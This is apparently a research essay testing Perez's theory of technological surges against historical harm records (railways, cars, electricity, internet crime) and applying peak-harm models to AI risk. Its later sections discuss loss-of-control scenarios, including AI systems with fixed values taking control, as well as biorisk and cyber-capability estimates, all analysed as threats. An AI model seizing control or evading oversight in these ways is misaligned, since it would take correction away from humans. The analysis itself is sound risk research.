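Perez's scheme has only five cases, and Perez chose them knowing about their crashes. Five would be a small sample even if she had chosen them neutrally. If crashes followed only 55% of technological revolutions, five revolutions in a row would still all end in crashes about one time in twenty.

The timing of past crashes is weaker evidence than the fact that they happened. In Perez's list, the first crash came 22, 19, 15, 21 and 29 years after the start of each surge. The average is 21 years, but the gaps vary too much for that to be a useful forecast. If the five gaps were exact and independent, the standard statistical range for a sixth would be about 6 to 37 years.

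The starting years are also much easier to identify afterwards. Perez starts the information surge with Intel's microprocessor in 1971, but an observer in the 1950s could reasonably have started it with the transistor, invented in 1947. If the surge began in 1947, the crash of 2000 came 53 years into it, when it should have been nearly over.

The theory is even harder to test because surges overlap. Perez expects a crash at the end of each frenzy, and debt crises in the last years of a surge, when the next one has already begun. Her theory can therefore fit the American railway panics of both 1873 and 1893, and few crashes would clearly contradict it.

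It is also unclear what would refute the theory. Perez was still waiting for a golden age nineteen years after the dot-com crash, which does not contradict the theory because a turning point has no set length. But a prompt golden age would have supported the theory, so the delay should count at least a little against it.

Perez's defence, that the regularity lies in the process, is reasonable. Seismologists know that strain builds up along a fault until the rock slips, and although they cannot name the year, this knowledge is still useful to builders. The links in Perez's account can also be tested separately. One is that finance builds ahead of demand, and Warren and Gildea find that past busts involved building ahead of paying customers. Another is that the infrastructure outlasts its investors, as British track and American fibre did.

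But this defence gives up the dates that a forecast of AI risk would need. If we cannot date the starting point, we cannot predict when a peak measured from it will come. Perez can fairly claim to have described how speculation pays for infrastructure, but that does not make "twenty to thirty years" a timetable.

### From the crash to broad use

The pattern contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that build-outs often crash. This is well supported for privately financed build-outs, as a strong tendency with many exceptions. Gildea's three in four is a sensible starting estimate, even if hindsight has pushed it up somewhat. The economics site EconoFact likewise says only that many past waves of innovation had busts along the way.

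The other claim is that broad use begins a predictable time after a crash. The counts of crashes don't support this, because they are based on share prices, not on how many people were using the technology. Testing it would require knowing the year adoption reached its halfway point for a large sample of build-outs, including those that never crashed. In the histories of railways, electricity and the internet, that year falls anywhere from several years before a crash to about three decades after one.

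Gildea's own examples differ just as much. Bicycles and nuclear power both went through a bust, but only bicycles went on to decades of widening use. The British bicycle boom collapsed in the late 1890s, and over the next half-century the bicycle became everyday transport for working people, with recorded cycling in Britain peaking in 1949. American utilities stopped ordering nuclear plants in the late 1970s. Plants already under construction raised nuclear power to about a fifth of the country's electricity by around 1990, and it has stayed near that level since.

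## When did accidents and misuse peak in past technologies?

Official counts of harm go back to the 1840s for British railways, 1900 for American roads and 2000 for internet crime in the United States. For each technology, we can look for the years when total harm and harm per use peaked, and compare them with the crash and the year of half adoption. The counts vary a lot in quality, and nobody kept good ones for boilers or electricity in the early decades.

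### British railways

Rail travel became much safer per journey within a few decades. In 1847–49, just after the Railway Mania collapsed, a British passenger was about five times as likely to die on a journey as in 1878. The Board of Trade, which oversaw the railways, reported one passenger death for every 45 million journeys in 1890, not counting passengers whose own carelessness had caused the accident (*The Railway Death-Rate*, Wellingborough & Kettering News, 1891). By 1934 the figure was one in 96 million, according to *Safe Railways*, a press report on the chief inspector's figures.

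Train accidents in Britain killed 18 passengers in 1890, an average of 18 a year in 1925–29 and 17 in 1934. The toll hardly changed because the risk per journey roughly halved while the number of journeys roughly doubled. The series has no real peak. A run of disasters doubled the risk per journey in 1874, but by 1877 it had fallen to about a ninth of that level. Some of the deadliest crashes came late. A triple collision at Harrow killed 112 people in 1952, and a crash at Lewisham killed 90 in 1957 (ORR, *175 years making Britain's railways safer*, 2015).

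The best-known British safety law followed a single crash. In June 1889 a crowded excursion train stalled on a hill near Armagh, in Ireland. The crew uncoupled the rear carriages so that the engine could pull the front ones over the top, but the brakes could not hold the rear carriages, which ran back into the next train. The crash killed 78 people and injured 260. *No Good Reason for the Government to Interfere* (Esbester, 2006) reports that for years governments had accepted the companies' promises to fit better brakes voluntarily. Three months after the crash, Parliament passed an act that ended this reliance on voluntary action.

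The act, which is still in the Irish Statute Book, let the Board of Trade order companies to make three changes on passenger lines. They had to adopt the block system, which keeps two trains from occupying the same stretch of track. They had to interlock points and signals, so that a signalman could not show a clear signal for a route he had not set. They also had to fit continuous brakes, which the driver or a guard could apply along the whole train at once. The act came 44 years after the crash in railway shares. The risk per journey had already been falling for about forty years, and the act sped up that decline.

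Far more railway workers died than passengers. ORR gives 788 worker deaths in 1874, the highest figure in the surviving counts, though an earlier year may have been worse. Companies had little obligation to report staff deaths until Parliament tried to compel them in 1871, and early returns were badly incomplete. In 1868, death certificates recorded 797 railway deaths of all kinds, while the companies reported 150.

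Worker deaths then fell. In 1887, according to *Shocking Rail Safety Report* (2024), trains killed 919 people, of whom 376 were trespassers, suicides, people on level crossings or other members of the public. At most 543 were therefore workers, so ORR's figure of 734 for that year looks wrong. According to Hansard, a minister told Parliament that 490 workers died in 1898. The fall is probably real, because officials widened the definition of an accident in 1895, which would have raised later counts.

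No law explains this early fall. Esbester finds no legislation specifically on the safety of railway workers between 1825 and 1893, and the main act came in 1900, 26 years after the worst recorded year. The signals and brakes that companies installed to protect passengers may have protected train crews too.

### American railways

American railways were more dangerous than British ones, and their toll peaked a generation later. In 1889 they killed 2.67 of every thousand workers, compared with 1.14 in Britain (Aldrich, *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*). They carried mostly freight, which was deadly work because men stood between moving cars to couple them and rode on top to work the brakes. Poor track and few signals also led to many derailments and collisions.

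Accidents also cost companies very little, so they saved little money by preventing them. Around 1900, only about half of the families of workers who died on the job received anything, and their average compensation was about half a year's pay.

Automatic couplers and better brakes began to spread in the late 1880s, partly because they made railways more productive, and Congress made them compulsory in 1893. They cut coupling deaths from 1.73 per thousand train crew in 1889 to 0.78 in 1901.

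Total railway deaths still kept rising. The 1880 census counted 2,541 people killed on the railways, more than 900 of them employees (JF Ptak Science Books, 2008). In 1907, 4,218 workers and 571 passengers died. Those are the highest numbers in the accident bulletins for 1902 to 1911, reproduced in *Historical Industry and Safety Overview*, a chapter from a 1970s review of railway safety.

The risk to each worker did not fall early either. In 1906 railways killed about 2.7 of every thousand employees, the same rate as in 1889. The couplers had removed one danger, but traffic had grown heavier. Deaths did fall relative to freight carried, since American freight traffic roughly tripled between 1890 and 1907 while worker deaths roughly doubled. Whether harm per use fell therefore depends on whether use is measured by workers employed or by freight carried.

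In the accident year after the financial panic of October 1907, the railways employed 14% fewer people and worker deaths fell by 40%, to 2,514. Aldrich notes that safety generally got worse in booms, when companies ran their lines at capacity and hired many new workers. A new liability law may also have helped in 1908, but deaths were back up to 3,778 by 1910, which suggests that the slump was the main cause of the drop.

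The lasting decline began after 1910. The rate of worker deaths fell from about 2.2 per thousand in 1910 to 0.5 two decades later, and the number of deaths fell from 1,836 in 1923 to 615 in 1931. In 1998–2002 the rate was 0.08 per thousand (Drudi, 2007), less than a thirtieth of the 1906 rate.

Historians disagree about why the rate fell. *Historical Industry and Safety Overview* gives much of the credit to the safety laws that Congress passed from 1893 onwards, on working hours, ash pans, signals and other matters. Aldrich thinks the specific rules after 1900 together did little, because they dealt with minor risks. He gives more credit to the 1908 law that made it easier for injured railway workers and their families to sue. A death that had once cost a railway perhaps $200 now cost about $2,000, and large companies set up safety departments. Aldrich explains the timing better, since couplers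 were already nearly universal by 1900 and the rate did not fall for good until after 1910. But Congress passed the hours law and the liability law within about a year of each other, so we cannot separate their effects by date.

### Boilers and electricity

Steam boilers were older than railways, and their explosions led to some of the first safety laws for any machine. Congress passed a weak law on steamboat boilers in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852, with federal inspectors and pressure tests. The worst American boiler disaster came in 1865, when the overcrowded steamboat *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi and more than a thousand people died. Congress did not require inspection of locomotive boilers until 1911, about eighty years after steam railways opened in the United States.

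Insurers and engineers' societies kept lists of boiler explosions, but no continuous count covers factories, ships and locomotives together, and nobody knows how many boilers were in use in most years. It is therefore uncertain when boiler deaths peaked and when the risk per boiler peaked.

The record for electricity is no better. In October 1889 a lunchtime crowd in Manhattan watched a lineman die among the overhead wires, and the city soon began cutting wires down. Insurers, electricians and architects agreed on a National Electrical Code in 1897. From the 1970s the code required ground-fault interrupters in the riskier parts of new homes, which cut the power in a fraction of a second if current is escaping through a person.

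Each of these steps probably saved lives, but no good data series shows how many. Death registration did not cover every American state until 1933, eight years after half of homes had electricity, so national death records are mostly missing for the period when wiring was crudest. Electrical fires are even harder to count, because a fire often destroys the evidence of its cause.

Electricity also removed older dangers. Electric motors replaced the shafts and belts in factories, which eliminated many of the moving parts that had maimed workers, and electric light made the remaining ones easier to see. Aldrich counts both among the reasons injury rates in American manufacturing fell by about 38% between 1926 and 1939. Counting only electrocutions would therefore overstate the net harm of electrification.

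### Cars

The American record for cars is the longest without a gap. *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026), a table from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), begins with 36 deaths in 1900. The death rate rose from about 23 per 100 million miles driven in 1904 to 41 in 1908, when 751 people died. The mileage behind these early rates must be a later reconstruction, since nobody was yet estimating it in 1913, according to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*. The rise may be partly an artefact, but it is plausible because cars were getting faster on roads full of horses and pedestrians, and most drivers were beginners.

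The traffic death rate then clearly fell, from 18.65 per 100 million miles in 1923 to 1.38 in 2023. It was 1.10 in 2025, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. Driving a mile was therefore riskiest before 1923.

Total US motor vehicle deaths peaked in 1972, at about 54,600. Deaths per mile had fallen by about three quarters since 1923, but Americans were driving about fifteen times as many miles. Deaths per head of population peaked in 1937, at 30.8 per 100,000. The peaks are therefore as much as half a century apart, depending on the measure.

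The stock-market crash of 1929 made little lasting difference to road deaths. They fell by about an eighth between 1931 and 1932, as people drove less, but by 1934 they were above their 1931 level. Deaths fell by about a sixth in 1974, after an oil embargo had made petrol scarce and expensive and Congress had imposed a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. They have never returned to their 1972 level.

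Safety rules for vehicles came late. Congress passed a vehicle safety law in 1966, and seat belts and padded dashboards soon became compulsory, according to the National Safety Council's *Deaths by Cause*. By then, deaths per mile had been falling for more than forty years because of better roads, brakes and tyres, more experienced drivers and quicker medical care. The rules still helped to keep the rate falling after the easier gains had been made. Deaths per mile were 64% lower in 2024 than in 1975, according to *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) from IIHS, which insurers fund.

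Two pieces of research ask whether other countries followed the same course. In 1949 the British statistician Reuben Smeed published a formula that fitted road deaths in twenty countries in 1938:

deaths = 0.0003 × (vehicles × population²)^(1/3)

Dividing both sides by population shows that deaths per person grow with the cube root of vehicles per person. Dividing by vehicles instead shows that deaths per vehicle fall as vehicles per person rise. If a country goes from one car for every eighty people to one for every ten, road deaths per person double, while deaths per car fall by three quarters.

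Smeed's formula describes the early period, when harm per use falls and total harm rises. It has no peak, so it cannot describe the later fall in total harm. It predicts about 95,000 road deaths for the United States in 2023, based on about 285 million vehicles and 334 million people. The actual number was 44,762.

The economists Elizabeth Kopits and Maureen Cropper compared road deaths with average income in 88 countries between 1963 and 1999. Deaths per person rose with income until it reached about $8,600 a head in 1985 prices, and then fell. As poorer countries grew richer, the number of vehicles rose faster than deaths per vehicle fell, while in rich countries deaths per vehicle fell faster. Countries reach that income decades apart, so the peak has no common date. But the pattern holds across countries with very different financial histories, which is evidence that the peak in road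 deaths has little to do with a speculative crash.

### The internet

Much of the internet's harm has come from misuse, and its early decades produced a wave of self-spreading programs called worms. The Slammer worm of January 2003 infected most vulnerable computers, roughly 75,000, in about ten minutes. Code Red in 2001, Blaster in 2003 and Sasser in 2004 also spread without anyone opening a file. They relied on millions of computers being online with no firewall and unpatched software.

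Microsoft turned on a firewall by default in a Windows update in August 2004, and automatic updates became common. Worms of this kind became much rarer, though WannaCry spread in a similar way in 2017. There are no reliable figures for the damage over time. The estimates newspapers printed at the time, often billions of dollars for a single worm, were mostly guesses about lost working hours.

Since then criminals have turned to methods that pay better. A worm that crashed computers earned its author nothing, but ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment for the key, could be very profitable once cryptocurrency let gangs collect money from strangers abroad. The FBI received more than 3,600 ransomware complaints in 2025, according to The National CIO Review's *FBI Cybercrime Report Reveals $20.8 Billion Lost in 2025*. The total number of attacks is surely much higher, because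 many firms prefer not to tell the police.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which opened in 2000, has the longest American record of internet crime. It received about 2,000 complaints a month in its early days and averaged more than 2,000 a day in the five years to 2024, according to the FBI. Reported losses have grown even faster.

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
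| 2015 | 288,000 | About $1 billion |
| 2024 | 859,532 | $16.6 billion |
| 2025 | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion |

The 2015 and 2024 loss figures come from ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*. Cybercrime losses rose by 26% in 2025, below the average of about 35% a year since 2015, but they had not yet peaked. Fraud, in which somebody tricks the victim into paying, made up 85% of the 2025 total (Help Net Security, *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark*, 2026). The 2025 report was the first with a section on scams that used AI, which accounted for about 4% of losses.

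Harm per use has not peaked either. Most American adults were already online in 2015, so growth in users explains almost none of the twentyfold rise in reported losses. People also do more online, but American online retail sales grew only about 3.5-fold over the same decade, so reported losses rose more than fivefold relative to online shopping. The average loss per complaint rose from about $3,500 to almost $21,000.

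One serious reason to doubt this is that IC3 counts only crimes that people report to it, as CyberScoop notes, and a growing share of victims may have heard of IC3. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) reports an estimate of $150 billion a year, about seven times the official figure, and Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026) mentions estimates above $500 billion. These figures differ so widely that the true level is very uncertain.

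The upward trend in losses is more certain than their size. If Americans had really lost $150 billion every year since 2015, IC3 would have recorded less than 1% of losses in 2015 and about 14% in 2025. Better reporting could explain part of that increase, and inflation of about a third explains a little more, but it would be surprising if together they explained all of it.

### When each kind of harm peaked

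The table compares these dates with the crash and the halfway year for each technology. For cars, the crash is the 1929 crash, and the halfway year is when about half of American families owned a car.

| Record | Crash | Halfway year | Worst year for total harm | Worst period for harm per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British rail passengers in train accidents | 1845 | 1859 (track) | No clear peak; about 18 deaths a year in 1890 and in the late 1920s | 1847–49 or earlier |
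| British railway workers | 1845 | 1859 (track) | 1874, or earlier (788 deaths) | Unknown; rate falling by the 1890s |
| American railway workers | 1873 and 1893 | About 1885 (track) | 1907 (4,218 deaths) | About 1906, in a record that starts in 1889 |
| American road users | 1929 | Mid-1920s (families with a car) | 1972 (about 54,600 deaths) | Before 1923 |
| Steam boilers | — | — | No good series | No good series |
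| American homes with electricity | 1893 and 1929 | 1925 | No good series | No good series |
| Internet crime reported to the FBI | 2000 | 2000 (adults online) | No peak by 2025 ($20.9 billion) | No peak by 2025 |

In the cases where the peak in total deaths can be dated, it came well after the financial crash. Deaths of British railway workers peaked 29 years after the crash and 15 years after half adoption, and American road deaths peaked 43 years after the crash and about 47 years after half adoption. Deaths of American railway workers peaked about 22 years after half adoption and either 34 or 14 years after the crash, depending on which panic counts as the crash. The British figure for half adoption is based on miles of track. Measured by passenger journeys, British railways had not reached half adoption by 1874, when the most workers died. These delays vary too much to predict the peak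 year for another technology.

They do support a weaker claim, that the worst accident toll tends to come decades after the excitement among investors. But it does not come when use is broadest. US road deaths peaked in 1972, when Americans drove about 1.3 trillion miles, less than half the roughly 3.2 trillion they drove in 2023. Deaths fell after that because deaths per mile dropped faster than mileage grew.

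Harm per use falls early less reliably. It did for drivers and British rail passengers, but not for American railway workers, who were in as much danger in 1906 as in 1889. British and American railways used much the same technology, and the British had used it longer, but the difference in death rates was due in good part to how they built the lines and how little a worker's death cost the company. A technology's age alone does not make it safer. With internet fraud, harm per use has risen.

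The financial crash had little visible effect on any of these records, except that deaths fell while business was slack. American railway deaths fell sharply after the panic of 1907 and road deaths dipped in the Depression, but both rose again within a few years. The British act of 1889 and the American car law of 1966 each came decades after a financial crash, and the immediate reason for both was deaths rather than lost savings.

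The biggest contrast in the table is between accidents and misuse. Rails don't adapt to inspections the way people who misuse a technology can, so each safety fix tends to last, and fixes accumulate. *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) estimates that the rate of fatal train accidents per train-kilometre in Britain fell by about 7.4% a year from 1967 to 2019, halving every nine years. *Promising stats in this year's AHSR* (Morse) reports that no passenger or railway worker died in a train accident in 2023/24.

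Deaths that depend on what people choose to do have been much harder to reduce, even on the same railways. Trespassing and suicide together accounted for 329 deaths in 1890, 358 in 1983 and 315 in 2014–15. Over the same period, worker deaths fell from roughly 500 a year to four. Neither trespass nor suicide is misuse in the strict sense, since neither is an attempt to hurt someone else, but signals and brakes could do little to prevent either.

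Criminals actively work around fixes. When British banks moved to cards with a chip and a PIN in the mid-2000s, counterfeiting cards became harder, and fraudsters shifted to online and telephone purchases, which didn't require the PIN. Likewise, firewalls stopped most worms, but they can't stop a pensioner from sending savings to someone who seems to be calling from the bank. A single method of attack can therefore peak and decline, as worms did within a few years of the dot-com crash, while total losses keep rising for another twenty years.

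## What decides the year in which harm peaks?

American road deaths fell after 1972 because deaths per mile usually dropped faster than driving grew. The same arithmetic applies to any technology. If use grows by 30% in a year and harm per use falls by 10%, total harm rises by 17%, because 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17. If use grows by only 5%, total harm falls. Total harm therefore peaks when use is growing as fast as harm per use is falling. The peak year doesn't depend on how dangerous each use is, so a very dangerous technology can be past its peak while a fairly safe one is still decades away from it.

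In symbols, let N(t) be the amount of use at time t and h(t) the harm per use, so that total harm is H(t) = N(t) × h(t). The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts:

growth rate of H = growth rate of N + growth rate of h

While a technology is getting safer, h falls. At the peak, H is neither rising nor falling, so N must be growing at the same percentage rate as h is falling.

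### A worked example

Getting a date out of this rule requires a formula for each trend. The simplest S-shaped curve is the logistic, in which use grows at the rate r × (1 − s). Here s is the share of eventual users who have already adopted the technology, and r is the growth rate at the very beginning, when almost nobody has. Suppose also that harm per use falls at a steady rate d. Setting the two rates equal gives r × (1 − s) = d, so harm peaks when adoption reaches the share

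s = 1 − d ÷ r

If 20% of a hypothetical technology's eventual users already have it, and r = 0.5 and d = 0.1 a year, harm peaks at 1 − 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 80% adoption. On a logistic curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows at the steady rate r. To reach the peak, that ratio has to grow sixteenfold, from 1 to 4 to 4 to 1, which takes ln(16) ÷ 0.5, or about 5.5 years.

| Case | r | d | Adoption at the peak | Years until the peak | Yearly harm at the peak (start = 1) | Harm over all years (first case = 100) |
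|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.1 | 80% | 5.5 | 2.3 | 100 |
| Adoption slows by half | 0.25 | 0.1 | 60% | 7.2 | 1.5 | 80 |
| Adoption and safety progress both slow by half | 0.25 | 0.05 | 80% | 11.1 | 2.3 | 200 |
| Safety progress doubles | 0.5 | 0.2 | 60% | 3.6 | 1.5 | 40 |

A crash might halve r by making money scarce. The peak would then come less than two years later than in the starting case and be about a third lower, because harm per use has longer to fall before most people adopt the technology. But if firms also cut their safety work and d halves, the whole process runs at half speed, so the peak is as high as in the starting case but takes twice as long to arrive, and total harm doubles.

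The height of the peak depends only on the ratio of d to r, but its date also depends on their sizes, so a late peak is not necessarily a low one. If d is larger than r, harm falls from the start. If harm per use is rising, as it has been for internet fraud, d is negative and the formula gives a share above 100%, so harm does not peak while the rise lasts.

### Does the peak come by itself?

Road-safety researchers have argued about this model for decades. In *Macroscopic models for traffic and traffic safety*, Siem Oppe fitted a logistic curve to traffic and a steadily falling curve to the death rate in the Netherlands, the United States, West Germany and Britain. The curves fit well, and Oppe concluded that the fall in deaths after about 1970 followed from them and needed no special explanation.

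Brüde and Elvik (2015), in *The turning point in the number of traffic fatalities*, disagree. They point out that if traffic grew by 6% a year for ever and the death rate fell by 5%, deaths would never stop rising. This doesn't refute Oppe, whose traffic curve levels off and so must eventually grow more slowly than the death rate falls. But it shows that the peak depends on the levelling off, and that the model alone cannot guarantee an early peak.

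Brüde and Elvik tested whether existing trends could explain the peak in road deaths by fitting trends to the years before it and extending them. In Norway, extending the 1952–70 trends gives a peak of 611 deaths in 1985, but deaths peaked at 560 in 1970. Traffic then grew faster than the old trend implied, so safety must have improved faster too, and the yearly fall in deaths per kilometre went from 2.8% to 5.2%. In Denmark the old trends continued almost unchanged, but across six countries Brüde and Elvik found more support for a change of trend. They warn governments not to expect a peak without acting.

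Splitting each record at its worst year exaggerates the change a little, since an unusually bad year ends one trend and starts the next. But one bad year can't explain why the death rate fell almost twice as fast for four decades. Brüde and Elvik are probably right that the peak came early because people sped up d, although their method cannot separate the effect of road-safety policy from other causes.

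It is doubtful that AI use will level off. People can only spend so many hours a day driving, but an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, can run without anyone attending to it. The amount of use could therefore keep growing long after everybody who wants AI has it.

### Why AI may not follow the curve

The model assumes that a unit of use stays roughly the same from year to year, except that it becomes safer. A mile driven in 1972 was much like a mile driven in 1952, but an hour's use of AI can accomplish far more this year than last. In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks that the best models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown almost sixfold a year. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, have since exceeded that trend.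 Longer tasks don't translate directly into more damage, because defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, but nobody can assume that harm per use will fall at a steady rate.

Use and harm per use can also rise for the same reason. As methods improve, developers need less computing power to train a model of a given quality. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes an access effect, in which more people can afford to train a model with a particular capability, and a performance effect, in which the same budget buys a better model. In its illustration, a large investor reaches the capability first, followed by a medium-sized organisation and then an individual, by which time the large investor has moved well ahead. On the roads, growth in traffic raised harm while safety improvements reduced it, but here the number of people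 with a dangerous capability and the power of the best models both increase.

The average harm per use can also be misleading, because a few users may do most of the damage. Suppose 100 million ordinary users each cause £1 of accidental damage a year, while 1,000 criminals each steal £1 million. Doubling the number of ordinary users raises total harm by 9%, while doubling the number of criminals raises it by 91%. In that case, the general public's adoption curve is almost no help in predicting when total harm will peak.

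Biological attacks are the extreme case. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers what would happen if AI enabled an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make pathogens as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan attacks. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, equivalent to an average of 12,000 extra deaths a year. Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths in a typical epidemic, and none from this cause in most years. The exact figures deserve little trust because they rest on expert judgement and a small number of past attacks, but they don't depend on how many ordinary chatbot users there are.

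Harms like this also require AI to reach a certain level of capability. Millions of people can use AI without any of them being able to do the harm until it reaches that level, after which the chance of harm depends on who has access. Access can spread quickly. AISI found in 2026 that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed ones by only 4 to 7 months on cybersecurity. A catastrophe may also happen only once. Road engineers made driving safer by studying thousands of crashes, but a loss of control over AI might leave nobody able to apply the lesson.

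### How yearly probabilities add up

For a catastrophe, the useful quantity is the chance that it happens in a given year if it hasn't already. Small yearly chances add up over time. If the chance is the same every year, p, then the chance of getting through n years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of catastrophe | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% a year | 3% | 9% |
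| 1.5% a year | 14% | 36% |
| 1% a month | 70% | 97% |

The two yearly figures come from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters on the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The forecasts were for 2028, so the table assumes that the chance stays the same for decades. Most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates after seeing the results of a trial of how much AI helps people with laboratory work in biology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

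When the chance of a catastrophe changes from month to month, adding the monthly chances gives a cumulative hazard, X. The probability that the catastrophe has happened by the end of those months is 1 − e^(−X), where e is about 2.718. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance each month for a year, which makes X = 0.12 and the probability about 11%. A 75% probability corresponds to X = 1.386.

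A catastrophe that can happen only once may be most likely to happen before the yearly risk peaks. If the chance of it happening in a given year, assuming it hasn't happened already, is 10% in the first year, then 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, it is most likely to happen in the third year. The probability of that is about 22%, higher than for the fourth or fifth year because there is a good chance that the catastrophe will have happened by then. The effect is small when the chance is about 1% a year, but large at the much higher chances that some forecasters give for loss of control.

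The speed of development also matters, and Gan separates two kinds of hazard to show how. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it builds up for as long as the model is there. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how much capability increases rather than how fast. Slower development adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, unless people use the extra time to make models safer.

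How much that time would help is very uncertain. Gan models the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outdoes the best human experts at almost everything. Gan starts from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the chance of losing control during those 18 months is 75% at full speed. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a scenario with the same 75% chance, and puts three quarters of the cumulative hazard in the second half of the rise in capability.

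In Gan's scenario, safety research would have to cut the strongest model's hazard by a factor of 57 to keep it below a risk ceiling of about 1% a month. That is nearly six halvings, which would take at least 17 months with all of a developer's computing power on safety. These figures come from judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, so d in the peak condition is close to unknown for loss-of-control risk.

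### Getting richer and getting safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, offer an economic reason to expect the yearly chance of catastrophe to rise and then fall. They mean an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. In their model new technology makes the world both richer and more dangerous, and a single planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. The yearly chance of catastrophe is

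δ = c × A^α × x^β

where c is a constant and A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that society could consume. The share it actually consumes is x, so spending more on safety lowers x. The exponent α shows how strongly technology raises the danger, and β how strongly safety spending reduces it.

While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them and the future they stand to lose is worth less. The planner spends nothing on safety, so x stays at 1 and the risk rises with technology. Once people are rich enough, another car or holiday adds little, and staying alive to enjoy the future is worth more. The planner then spends on safety and lowers x year after year. The risk peaks when safety spending starts to push it down faster than technology pushes it up, which is another form of the peak condition. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential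 risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality first rises and then falls as a country grows richer.

The result holds only if β is larger than α, meaning that a society could make itself safer by freezing its consumption and spending all further growth on safety. The value of extra consumption must also fall fairly quickly as people get richer. Economists measure how quickly it falls with a number γ, and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. If γ is exactly 1, the yearly chance of catastrophe falls, but so slowly that one eventually happens. If γ is below 1, the yearly chance settles at a constant level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics.

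Their simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and sets today's risk at 0.1% a year. The risk rises by 2% a year until about 2049 and then declines, in the long run by 0.4% a year. They chose the parameters partly so that the peak would come around then, so the date is not a prediction. The shape of the curve is more informative. Humanity's chance of surviving from 2024 onwards is about 65%, with about a 3% chance of catastrophe before the peak and about 32% after it. About nine tenths of the danger comes after the peak because the risk falls much more slowly than it rose.

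Faster growth can make this society safer because the society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. Jumping ten years ahead in the simulation raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. These results apply to risk from having a technology, which is equivalent to Gan's state hazard. If the danger comes from developing new technology, faster growth can raise the total risk, lower it or leave it unchanged. In a later version (December 2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

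David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* criticised a 2020 draft that Aschenbrenner wrote alone, in which consumption drove the risk. People who worry about AI or engineered pathogens usually blame technology instead. The newer model makes technology the driver, which largely meets this objection. Thorstad's other main objection still stands. Safety benefits the whole world, so each country has a reason to let others pay for it, and politicians who face an election every few years have little reason to protect distant generations. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could overturn their results. They cite Toby Ord's estimate that in 2020 the world was spending only about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, though they think this leaves out a lot, such as the cost of regulation.

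The model's assumed pace of growth is a bigger problem for applying it to AI than its assumption of a planner. It assumes that technology grows by 2% a year, which gives people decades to get rich and change their priorities. If the most dangerous stage of AI lasts 18 months, as in Gan's scenario, societies would hardly be richer by the end of it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that the safety spending may never come if AI systems whose values are already fixed take control before people are rich enough to want it.

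## Where does AI stand in the cycle in late 2026?

Using the installation-then-deployment pattern to make a forecast for AI requires deciding where AI stands in it. Writers on the subject give three answers. One is that broad deployment is possible now, another is that it will come after a crash that may be decades away, and the third includes no date.

### An old surge, a new surge or a single build-out

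Perez places AI in the surge that began with Intel's microprocessor in 1971, and compares AI with plastics. Chemical firms developed nylon, polystyrene and synthetic rubber in the 1930s, midway through the age of mass production. These materials soon changed almost every industry, made some skills worthless and wrecked the economies of several countries that exported natural materials. But they belonged to the mass-production surge and did not start one of their own. In her view, AI likewise belongs to an existing surge, because it depends on the internet, which depends on powerful computers. She thinks it could become that surge's third leap, after the microprocessor and the internet.

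On this placement, AI needs no crash of its own before it spreads widely. The surge has already had two frenzies and lacks only its golden age. Perez blames the delay mostly on politics. In her account, industry in the 1930s had enormous unused potential because demand was too low. After the war, governments created that demand by favouring suburbs, where each new house needed appliances and a car, and by building welfare states that let workers afford them. Perez wants governments to do something similar now with green investment, and to steer finance back towards firms that produce things. According to a summary in her list of *Articles and Blogs*, a 2022 essay gives six reasons for the delay, chiefly China and a global financial system detached from production.

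Deployment is therefore close in the sense that the technology is ready, but that has been true for a long time. The same list includes a 2017 talk about a "New Golden Age" and a 2021 article called "The Golden Age at our Doorsteps".

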